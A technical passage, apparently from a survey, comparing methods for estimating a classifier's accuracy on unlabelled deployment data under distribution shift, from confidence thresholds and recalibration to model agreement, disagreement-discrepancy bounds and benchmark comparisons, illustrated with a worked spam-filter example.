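To apply ATC to the spam filter, suppose that confidences vary within each kind of message, averaging 0.95 on A and 0.70 on B, and that every confidence on B is below every confidence on A. The threshold must have 10% of the reference data below it, which would be impossible if all B messages had the same confidence. Here the lowest 10% are the lower half of the B messages, so the threshold is B's median confidence. In deployment, B makes up half of the batch, so 25% of messages are below the threshold and ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%. The true accuracy is 82.5%, which calibrated average confidence estimates correctly.

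Garg and colleagues explain that ATC can misjudge individual predictions and still estimate accuracy correctly, as long as its two kinds of mistake cancel. The threshold guarantees this only on the reference data. The next table shows ATC's mistakes per 1,000 messages if the filter is equally accurate on the upper and lower halves of B.

| ATC's mistake | Reference | Deployment, first version |
|---|---|---|
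| Counts a correct prediction as wrong | 70 | 175 |
| Counts a wrong prediction as right | 70 | 100 |

The surplus of 75 in deployment makes the estimate 7.5 points too low.

ATC would be exactly right if the filter made no mistakes on A and were wrong on half of B. The reference error would still be 10% and the threshold would still be B's median, so ATC would count half of B as wrong however common B became. Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple model with two features, where one always indicates the class and the other is only correlated with it. All the classifier's errors are in one group, such as the inputs where the second feature points to the wrong class. ATC's estimate is then correct, given enough data, for any mix of the two groups. The proof assumes that the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. If the reliable feature takes a narrower range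 of values in deployment, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

In the original ATC experiments, its estimates were typically two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but its error was still as high as 18 points on some sets with new subtypes. Temperature scaling usually helped, but with two classes it can't change an ATC estimate because it preserves the order of the confidences.

### Recalibrating for the deployment inputs

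Confidence can be made to fit the deployment data by calibrating on reference examples that have density-ratio weights. *Expectation Consistency Loss* calls this the mainstream approach to calibration under covariate shift. Białek and colleagues use it in Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which has four steps:

1. Use a domain classifier to estimate the density-ratio weight w of each reference example.
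2. Fit a function c(s) that predicts the label from the classifier's score s on the reference data, giving each example its weight.
3. Apply c to the scores of the deployment inputs.
4. Use these probabilities to calculate the expected accuracy, as CBPE does.

If y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, the function in step 2 is

c(s) = (average of w · y at score s) / (average of w at score s).

The subkinds B1 and B2 show what the weights add. B1, with 85% spam, rises from 16% of the reference data to 20% of the deployment data, so its weight is 1.25. B2, with 10% spam, rises from 4% to 30%, so its weight is 7.5. The filter gives both a score of 0.70, and the weighted share of spam at that score is

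(0.16 × 1.25 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 7.5 × 0.10) / (0.16 × 1.25 + 0.04 × 7.5) = 0.40.

PAPE therefore replaces 0.70 with 0.40 and estimates the accuracy at 67.5%, which is correct. CBPE keeps 0.70 and estimates 82.5%. PAPE's correction works only if the domain classifier receives a feature that separates B1 from B2, although the spam filter doesn't need one.

Ordinary reweighting also gives 67.5% here, but the two methods differ when the weights are poor. If the domain classifier has learned nothing, so that all weights are 1, reweighting returns the old accuracy. PAPE becomes CBPE, which still counts how many deployment messages have a low score and would return the correct 82.5% in the original example without subkinds.

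On US census data, the weights reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates by about a tenth compared with CBPE. PAPE makes the same assumptions as reweighting by input. In the version published in 2025, Białek and colleagues limit the method to two-class classifiers on tabular data.

### Calibrating class by class

Correcting the confidence of all predictions in the same way can hide opposite errors in different classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues write in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Their tool MOVAL, which builds on work they first presented in 2022, fits a separate temperature, confidence difference or threshold for each predicted class.

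Correcting each predicted class separately solves both problems in the spam example. For the overconfident filter, a temperature of 1.56 lowers the confidence to 0.95 for messages it calls legitimate, and a temperature of 2.59 lowers it to 0.70 for messages it calls spam. For ATC, 5% of A and 30% of B fall below their separate thresholds. Every version then estimates the accuracy at 82.5%. This works so well because the filter's predicted class matches the kind of message, so correcting for each class also corrects for each kind.

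Li and colleagues tested the change on 197 shifts in three image classification tasks. It reduced the mean error of ATC with temperature scaling from 4.45 to 2.93 points, and that of DoC from 10.40 to 9.76. For the F1 score, it reduced the mean error across methods from 21.25 to 13.95 points, which is still too large for many uses. MOVAL can also average several confidence scores, and the team found this combination the most reliable.

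Class-wise calibration is only partly robust to label shift, although they describe it as robust. It assumes that predictions of "spam" are right as often as before, and label shift changes how often they are right. In the earlier half-and-half batch under label shift, the filter was right on 73% of A messages and 94% of B messages, while class-wise calibration would give 95% and 70%. The overall estimate of 82.5% is close to the true 83.7% only because these two errors nearly cancel. In an extreme test by Li and colleagues, where the deployment data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, class-wise calibration reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

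It also needs enough reference examples of each predicted class. For rare classes, MOVAL can share one parameter among a group of classes.

### Using the spread of predictions over the classes

Average confidence ignores which classes a classifier predicts. If a filter marks half of all messages as spam but only 22.5% are spam, at least 27.5% of its predictions are wrong, however confident the filter is. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses this using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

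When 1,000 predictions are matched one-to-one with a list of 1,000 labels, the distance between a prediction and its label can be defined as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label. If the labels are the classifier's pseudo-labels, the smallest possible average distance is 1 minus the average confidence. Zang and colleagues prove that no other list of labels gives a smaller average distance. Average confidence is therefore based on the most favourable labels possible, which helps explain why it tends to overestimate accuracy.

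Confidence optimal transport, a method from 2023, uses labels in the proportions of the reference data instead and takes the average cost as the estimated error. The spam filter's reference data contain 820 legitimate messages and 180 spam messages per 1,000. The cheapest matching for the half-and-half batch is:

| Messages | Matched label | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Legitimate | 500 | 0.05 |
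| B | Spam | 180 | 0.30 |
| B | Legitimate | 320 | 0.70 |

The average cost is 0.303, so the estimated accuracy is 69.7%. That is 12.8 points too low for the first version, in which the share of spam has really risen to 37.5%. The method assumes class frequencies haven't changed, so it treats the extra spam predictions as mistakes.

The gain can be large where that assumption is reasonable. Zang and colleagues used 71 recordings of radar echoes from the sea, in which waves of changing strength hide buoys and ships. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and estimated its error on the other 70, assuming the class proportions were nearly constant. The table gives mean errors in points, averaged so that rare severe failures count as much as common mild ones.

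| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| DoC | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The last method fits a threshold on the reference data and counts the matches whose cost exceeds it, as ATC does with confidences. A few extreme costs therefore have less influence on the estimate.

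Other scores measure the spread without a list of labels. Deng and colleagues favour the nuclear norm. They put the class probabilities of n inputs into a matrix with one row per input and one column for each of the k classes, add up its singular values, and divide by √(n · min(n, k)). For two classes, the result is 1 if all predictions are certain and evenly split between the classes, 0.71 if all are certain and for the same class, and 0.5 if all are fifty-fifty. The score therefore falls both when a classifier becomes unsure and when it starts predicting the same class for every input.

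Estimating accuracy from the nuclear norm requires a fitted line. For fixed classifiers on many test sets, the nuclear norm had a mean R² of 0.984, compared with 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. Most of these test sets had balanced classes. When Deng and colleagues made the most common class more than 2.5 times as frequent as the rarest, the nuclear norm became less reliable, while average confidence and DoC still followed accuracy well. This is because the nuclear norm also depends on how evenly the predictions are split between classes. The spam filter's predictions are more evenly split in deployment than on the reference data, so its nuclear norm rises from 0.825 to 0.834, although its accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%.

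### Counting distant inputs as errors

A network can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, therefore add a nearest-neighbour check to ATC. It uses the distances to the neighbours but not their labels:

1. For each input, calculate the average distance to its 25 nearest training examples in the classifier's embedding.
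2. Set a distance limit that 99% of the reference examples meet.
3. Count a deployment prediction as right only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and its distance is within the limit.

A refined version sets a separate distance limit for each predicted class.

In the earlier batch, where a tenth of the messages are of the new kind C, the true accuracy is between 74.25% and 84.25%. With class-wise confidence thresholds, which give the right accuracy on A and B, the check counts every C message as an error and returns 74.25%, the lowest possible value. It may also reject about 1% of the familiar messages. The estimate is deliberately cautious. A team could report the share of rejected inputs to show how much the estimate depends on counting them as errors.

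Roschewitz and Glocker tested the check on 13 image tasks, with 18 to 259 models per task. The table gives mean errors in points for some of the test sets. These results use one confidence threshold for all classes and a separate distance limit for each class.

| Deployment data | ATC | ATC with distance check | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (close to the original data) | 1.9 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
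| ImageNet, sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 26.8 | 18.0 | 31.7 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of animals) | 18.0 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| Tissue images from other sites (PathMNIST) | 2.7 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Tissue images with other staining (Camelyon17) | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| House numbers, for a handwriting classifier | 49.5 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Paintings, sketches and cartoons (PACS) | 46.0 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
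| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 7.2 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

The check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30% across all tasks, or 13% when ATC already had a temperature and a confidence threshold for each class. It made ATC worse only on the wildlife photographs, where some classes were missing from the reference data, so the team couldn't set reliable distance limits. On PACS, the check reduced the error, but the error remained high. Roschewitz and Glocker warn that under such extreme shifts the check may reject many images that the classifier gets right.

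Optimal transport gave better estimates on several tasks but was much slower, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of deployment inputs. For one large ImageNet model, optimal transport took over 3,500 seconds to produce an estimate, compared with 300 for ATC with the distance check.

### What happens under concept drift

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) states that confidence-based estimators fail under concept drift, because a model can stay confident in predictions that are now wrong. Each method gives the same estimate for both versions of the spam filter's deployment data. A positive error means the estimate is too high.

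| Method | Estimate | Error, first version | Error, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, CBPE or DoC | 82.5% | 0 | +15 |
| PAPE | 82.5% | 0 | +15 |
| ATC | 75% | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| ATC with class-wise thresholds | 82.5% | 0 | +15 |
| Optimal transport with the old class frequencies | 69.7% | −12.8 | +2.2 |

Optimal transport gives the closest estimate in the second version because the share of spam there, 22.5%, is near the old 18%, not because it detected the new rule. If the spam share of B had risen to 90%, the true accuracy would be 92.5% and the same estimate would be almost 23 points too low.

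The distance check and the nuclear norm can't distinguish the two versions either, but knowing the current class frequencies from another source would help. If a team knew that 22.5% of current messages were spam, it could conclude that the filter's accuracy was at most 72.5%, and optimal transport with the new frequencies would estimate it at 71.5%. Average confidence would still be 82.5%. Gradual drift may also be easier to follow. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* cites a 2025 method by Koebler and colleagues that can give reliable estimates when the shift is smooth and gradual, but not when the rule changes abruptly.

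## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

If two classifiers give the same input different labels, we know without the true label that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement-based methods therefore run several classifiers on the unlabelled deployment data and count how often their predictions match. The second classifier is usually another trained network, but it can also be the majority vote of an input's neighbours.

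### What disagreement implies

Let f and g be two classifiers with accuracies a and b, and let D be the share of deployment inputs on which they disagree. If one is right and the other wrong, they disagree. In the difference

a − b = P(f right, g wrong) − P(f wrong, g right),

both probabilities therefore lie between 0 and D, which gives

|a − b| ≤ D.

This bound holds under any shift, including concept drift. The original spam filter and the one that labels every message legitimate disagree on every B message, so D is 50% in both versions of the deployment data. The original filter is 20 points more accurate in the first version and 10 points less accurate in the second, both within the bound. The bound is most useful when D is small and one model's accuracy is known. If a filter is right on 90% of current messages and its replacement disagrees with it on 2% of them, the replacement is right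 on 88% to 92%.

Disagreement also sets a minimum for the error. Each disagreement involves at least one mistake, so the two error rates add up to at least D. Disagreement sets no useful maximum, because both classifiers can give the same wrong answer. *Probability Contracts* (2026) measured how much error disagreement misses when language models report the probability of the same event twice. If the reports are 0.6 and 0.7 and the true probability is 0.9, the mean error is 0.25, but the gap between the reports only shows that the mean error is at least 0.05. Across the set-ups tested, the gap accounted for 11% to 52% of the mean error.

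### Independent and shared errors

With two classes, the classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the agreement A is

A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

For a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. Someone who knows A and b can solve for a:

a = (A + b − 1) / (2b − 1).

With three classifiers, all the accuracies can be unknown. The formula can be rewritten as 2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1), and the three pairs give three such equations. Agreements of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, provided all three are better than guessing.

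Independence is a strong assumption. If s is the share of inputs on which both classifiers are wrong, the agreement is A = a + b − 1 + 2s, whether or not the classifiers are independent. The table keeps the true accuracies at 90% and 80% and changes only s. The last column shows what someone who knows b would estimate for a if they assumed independence.

| Both wrong | Agreement | Estimate of a |
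|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 83% |
| 2% (independent) | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 117% |

If g repeats just half of f's mistakes, f appears perfect. Classifiers inevitably share some mistakes when the input doesn't determine the label. For example, every filter that calls B spam is wrong about the same legitimate B messages.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a more general result for models that share one representation of their input. For example, suppose several spam filters can only distinguish two types of message, A and B. Each filter independently labels a B message "spam" with probability 0.9 and an A message "spam" with probability 0.1. Any two filters agree on 82% of messages regardless of what fraction of each type is really spam, but their accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 90% depending on those fractions.

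Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, tried to make the second classifier repeat fewer of f's mistakes. They start with a "check model" and use its rate of agreement with f as the estimate of f's accuracy. This works if the check model agrees with f where f is right and disagrees where f is wrong. The first condition usually holds well enough because both models learned from the same labels, but the second often fails. If f is 80% accurate, and the check model agrees with 98% of its correct predictions and half of its mistakes, the estimate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50% = 88.4%.

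One method replaces the check model with an ensemble of separately trained models. Its members don't have to give the correct answer where the classifier f is wrong, as long as their answers differ from one another. When most members disagree with f on an input, the method gives that input a pseudo-label different from f's prediction. A new ensemble trained partly on these pseudo-labelled inputs then finds more of f's mistakes. On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, one version reduced the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70% compared with earlier methods.

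### Disagreement between two training runs

Two training runs of the same neural network produce slightly different networks because of random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If both networks have an error rate of ε, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2ε of the examples. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that the disagreement rate was close to ε when the two networks were trained on separate datasets. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same for networks trained on identical data, which one would expect to disagree much less. The table gives their averages over 100 networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, without distribution shift.

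| What differs between the runs | Error | Disagreement | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 |
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 |
| Order of the examples | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 |

They proved that the rate at which two runs disagree equals the error rate of a run, on average, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. For two classes, take all inputs that a fraction q of runs would call spam. Calibration means that a fraction q of these inputs really are spam. A second run's prediction and the true label are then each "spam" with probability q, so a first run differs from either with the same probability, 2q(1 − q), as in the proof of Cover and Hart's result.

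In the first version of the spam filter example, if every run learns to call A legitimate and B spam, the runs never disagree, but each misclassifies 17.5% of messages. The ensemble is not calibrated, because it unanimously calls B spam when only 70% of B is spam.

The calibration has to hold on the deployment data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on four styles of picture (photos, art, cartoons and sketches), training on one style and testing on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly equalled error except from photos to cartoons, from photos to sketches, and from sketches to photos.

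Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the ensemble was less well calibrated on inputs where its members disagreed more, and that calibration was even worse on shifted images. They point out that the expected disagreement is the ensemble's own estimate of its error, so the method is closely related to average confidence.

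Later tests under shift support their doubts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, used disagreement between runs as an estimate of error on 18 groups of shifted images. The estimate was off by 14.9 points on average, and by more than 30 on two groups.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Agreement can be a poor estimate of accuracy and still change with the data in the same way as accuracy does. Miller and colleagues had shown that, on many shifted datasets, the accuracies of different models on the old and new data lie close to a straight line. Fitting that line requires labels from the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreements between pairs of neural networks lie on almost the same line, which one can fit without labels. The method has four steps:

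1. For every pair of models, measure the agreement on the reference data and on the deployment data.
2. Convert each agreement with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the points lie closer to a line. It turns 50% into 0 and 95% into 1.64.
3. Fit a line through the points, with the reference value on one axis and the deployment value on the other.
4. Convert a model's reference accuracy with Φ⁻¹, apply the line, and convert the result back.

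On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a model with 95% reference accuracy, this line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3%. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the model's own agreements in deployment. For each pair, the line implies that

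mean deployment accuracy = deployment agreement + slope × (mean reference accuracy − reference agreement),

with every quantity converted by Φ⁻¹ and the means taken over the two models. With at least three models, there are enough such equations to solve for each accuracy separately. The table compares ALine-D with using agreement itself as the estimate.

| Deployment data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², agreement | Error, ALine-D (points) | Error, plain agreement (points) |
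|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
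| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

On the last two datasets neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line, and the estimates are worse. A team can detect this without labels from the low R² of the agreements, an advantage over methods that offer no such check. However, a high R² does not guarantee accurate estimates. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreements fit a line almost perfectly, but its slope differs from that of the accuracies, and the estimation error is 3.9 points.

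The two lines have been observed to match for neural networks on particular benchmarks. Baek and colleagues found that for other classifiers, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, agreements can also lie on a line, but a different one from the accuracies. Like every label-free estimate, the method also can't distinguish the two versions of the spam data.

ALine-D needs many models, but they can be copies of a single network saved during training. When Baek and colleagues applied it this way, its error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

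Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data, which developers then adapt to a task with a little further training, called fine-tuning. They pose a harder problem because models fine-tuned from the same starting point may share too many mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways to make the models differ: random initial values for the final layer, a different order of examples, and a different tenth of the training data. The table gives the error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true value, not in percentage points.

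| What differs | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only the random final layer reliably produced matching lines. With the other two, the models agreed on the shifted data almost as often as on the original data, so the agreement line gave too small an estimate of the loss of accuracy. Here too, R² could be high even when the line was wrong. On language tasks, combining models started from different foundation models also worked.

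### Bounding the error with a critic

The methods so far compare f with models trained to be accurate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second model, the critic, to make f look as bad as possible. Their central quantity is the disagreement discrepancy between f and a critic h:

Δ(f, h) = disagreement in deployment − disagreement on the reference data.

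If h were the true labelling rule, disagreement with it would be error, and Δ would be exactly the increase in f's error. The true rule is unknown, so they search for a critic with the largest possible Δ and assume that the true increase is no larger. Then

deployment error ≤ reference error + Δ(f, h) + a sampling term.

The sampling term is √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)), where n is the number of reference examples, m is the number of deployment inputs and δ is the allowed failure probability. For δ = 1%, it adds 10.7 percentage points when n and m are both 1,000, and 3.4 when both are 10,000.

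For two classes, the critic is trained like an ordinary classifier, with f's predictions as the labels for reference inputs and the opposite labels for deployment inputs. In the spam example, if critics can only assign one label to each kind of message, the best critic labels every message legitimate. It disagrees with the filter on 20% of reference messages and 50% of deployment messages, so Δ is 30 points. Without the sampling term, the bound on the error is 10% + 30% = 40%.

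The true error is 17.5% in the first version and 32.5% in the second, so the bound holds in both, although its value is the same for each. It would fail if less than a quarter of B were spam. The assumption limits how badly the rule can have changed, and the limit depends on which critics are allowed. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of the network's features or of its logits as critics. Using the features allows more critics, which makes the bound more likely to hold but looser.

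In tests on 11 image benchmarks, the bound held for every shift when it used features, but it was 28.1 points from the true error on average. Using logits reduced that gap to 15.0 points, and the bound still held for 98.9% of shifts. The four confidence-based estimators tested for comparison were closer on average but avoided underestimating the error in at most 30% of cases.

The bound was predictably less reliable for domain-adversarial training methods, which are designed to make reference and deployment inputs look alike in the network's features. A critic that takes only those features as input can hardly agree with f on the reference inputs and disagree with it on the deployment inputs, so Δ is small even if f makes many mistakes. With logits, the bound held for only 75% of shifts under these methods.

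Mishra and Liu (2025) try to tighten the bound with overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (*ODD*). Where reference and deployment inputs overlap, the critic has to agree with f on reference inputs and disagree with it on similar deployment inputs, and it often disagrees more than necessary. ODD therefore trains a domain classifier and weights each deployment input's contribution to the disagreement by the probability that the input comes from deployment, so inputs that could equally well be reference data count for less.

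This also assumes that, within the overlap, f makes no more mistakes in deployment than on the reference data. If we count both A and B as overlap in the spam example, the assumption fails even without concept drift, because B has become more common. The bound would be 10%, below the true error of 17.5%. The weights avoid this problem here because each message in B has a weight of 5/7, which is enough for the critic to keep disagreeing on B.

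The next table gives the results of Mishra and Liu, who reran the original method on nearly the same benchmarks and added a dataset of online comments. The table omits domain-adversarial training.

| Version | Original: distance from true error (points) | Original: bound holds | ODD: distance from true error (points) | ODD: bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 28.4 | 100% | 25.4 | 98.9% |
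| Logits | 15.3 | 98.9% | 11.9 | 93.4% |
| Logits, no sampling term | 10.0 | 68.1% | 9.4 | 49.5% |

With logits, ODD's bound is 3.4 points closer to the true accuracy on average, but it fails for about one shift in fifteen instead of one in ninety. When it fails, it overestimates accuracy by 2.9 points on average. Without the sampling term, it fails about half the time, so it is no longer useful as a bound.

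### Correlated errors in language models

Developers often have several language models judge the same output, or ask one model several times, and treat agreement as a sign of correctness. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked four models to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. At least two of the four were within one step of each other in 56 of 57 attempts, but all four named the same step in only three. The two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or OpenAI o3. They also tended to place the mistake earlier, while the older models more often answered that there was none. The paper concludes that the four judges amount to only two opinions, and that agreement overstates reliability unless it is measured between the GPT-6 judges and the older models.

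Agreement on a wrong answer is also more likely when few wrong answers are plausible. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) quantifies this for repeated answers to one question. Suppose that no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/L of all wrong answers. The most common answer must then be correct if it makes up more than 1/L of all answers, right and wrong. With L = 3, a share of 40% is enough. With L = 1, all mistakes can fall on the same wrong answer, so even unanimous agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct. This is always the case for a two-class classifier, because each input has only one possible wrong answer. Estimating L requires the correct answers, so one has to measure it on labelled questions and hope that the estimate also holds for the unlabelled ones.

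Agreement can still be a useful signal where it tracks correctness. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) sample two answers to each of many unlabelled questions and record only whether they match. They use these records to learn how to convert a score for a single answer, such as its token probabilities, into the chance that a second answer would agree. This made confidence considerably better calibrated to correctness in tests of nine models on mathematics and general questions. Their guarantee covers only the chance of agreement, and the remaining gap between agreement and correctness cannot be measured from unlabelled questions.

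### A foundation model as an outside reference

If models with the same training share their mistakes, a model with very different training should be a better check. Li and colleagues use the foundation model CLIP, or the similar SigLIP, to assess ordinary image classifiers. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

1. Rescale the foundation model's probabilities with a temperature so that they are as close as possible to the classifier's on the deployment data. Without this, CLIP's probabilities are almost equal for all classes.
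2. Average the two models' probabilities for each input, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score the classifier by multiplying its probability for each class by the averaged one and adding up the products.
4. Count the prediction as right if the score is above a threshold, fitted on the reference data as in ATC.

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. If CLIP gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the score is 0.75. If CLIP instead gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7, the score falls to 0.61.

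On the 18 groups of shifted images, the mean estimation error was 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP. Treating the foundation model's own predictions as the true labels was worse, with errors of 10.3 and 9.2 points. But when Li and colleagues replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, the error rose only to 8.1 points. Most of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own confidence and the fitted threshold, with CLIP reducing the error by about 1.6 points.

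That contribution varies widely between tasks. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, the error with CLIP was 2.1 points, compared with 7.0 for disagreement between training runs. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the error with CLIP was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for plain average confidence. SigLIP had the lowest average error, 5.7 points, when used with a fixed temperature instead of the one learned from the deployment data. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose the outside model, and a team without labels couldn't tell from the estimates which of these settings to trust.

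## How the estimators compare on the same data

The estimation errors reported in the preceding sections come from different classifiers and test sets, so they don't show which estimator is best. A fair comparison runs several estimators on the same predictions. Most recent comparisons of this kind cover covariate shift or a mixture of shifts. Nearly all come from teams that developed one of the estimators, and the team's own method usually performed best.

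### Covariate shift in census records

Białek and colleagues took five yes-or-no tasks from US census data, such as predicting employment, in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of classifier on data from 2015, used 2016 as reference data, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 on batches of 2,000 people. After removing small datasets and useless classifiers, they had 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,675 batches.

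The paper divides each error by a standard error, the amount by which a measurement on 2,000 people typically varies by chance. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, one standard error is 0.9 percentage points. The table gives results from the May 2024 version of the paper. AUROC measures how well the classifier's scores separate the two classes. The root mean square (RMS) gives more weight to large errors than the mean does.

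| Estimator | Accuracy, mean error | Accuracy, RMS error | AUROC, mean error | F1, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change assumed | 1.62 | 2.88 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 5.41 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.79 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC with a fitted line | 1.13 | 1.80 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Reweighting by input | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

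Reverse testing trains a new model on the classifier's predictions for the deployment data, then tests that model on the labelled reference data. Its accuracy estimates were worse than simply assuming that performance had not changed. ATC was barely better than that assumption for accuracy and worse for the other two measures.

The differences among the best three estimators are small. PAPE's mean accuracy error is 0.07 standard errors lower than reweighting's, or about 0.06 percentage points for the 80% classifier. Even an estimator that gave the expected accuracy exactly would have a mean error of about 0.8 standard errors, because the measured accuracy of each batch varies by chance.

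The RMS column separates the methods more clearly. Chance contributes about 1 to each value, and the squares of independent errors add up, so PAPE's error without chance is about √(1.28² − 1) = 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.0 for reweighting, 1.4 for CBPE and 2.7 for assuming no change. CBPE is about as good as reweighting on average but makes more large errors.

The ranking may also depend on batch size. In another test, with batches of 100 to 5,000 people, every method estimated AUROC less accurately on smaller batches, and reweighting worsened the most.

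The test suited PAPE and reweighting because it compared each state with itself one or two years later. In their study of tabular data, Liu and colleagues attributed most of the accuracy loss between places to concept drift, but only 13% of the loss in their one comparison over time. In slides for NeurIPS 2025, Białek and colleagues warn that PAPE "is not guaranteed to work" under concept drift or when deployment inputs fall outside the range of the reference data. Three of the 2024 version's four authors worked at NannyML, the company whose monitoring package includes CBPE.

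### Images from new sources

On images, the errors are several times larger. Li and colleagues, who developed FRAP, compared it with estimators from most of the other families on 18 groups of shifted images. Eight groups contain natural variation, such as newly collected photographs, and eight contain artificial corruptions. The first two columns below give the average error for each of these two sets, in percentage points. The last column gives the highest error on any of the 18 groups.

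| Estimator | Natural variation | Artificial corruptions | Highest group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 17.1 | 13.2 | 23.6 |
| Average confidence | 15.4 | 11.5 | 22.1 |
| DoC | 15.9 | 12.0 | 22.4 |
| Disagreement between training runs | 16.2 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| ATC | 9.5 | 7.9 | 19.5 |
| Optimal transport | 10.1 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.9 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 4.9 | 7.8 | 12.4 |

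FRAP was the only method in the table with smaller errors on natural variation than on artificial changes. CLIP was trained on a great variety of real pictures, so it probably adds more information about a new photograph than about an artificially blurred one. Which method is more accurate also depends on the dataset, which the averages don't show. On handwritten digits, average confidence had an error of 2.0 points and ATC 10.3, but on natural variants of ImageNet, average confidence had an error of 5.8 and ATC 2.5.

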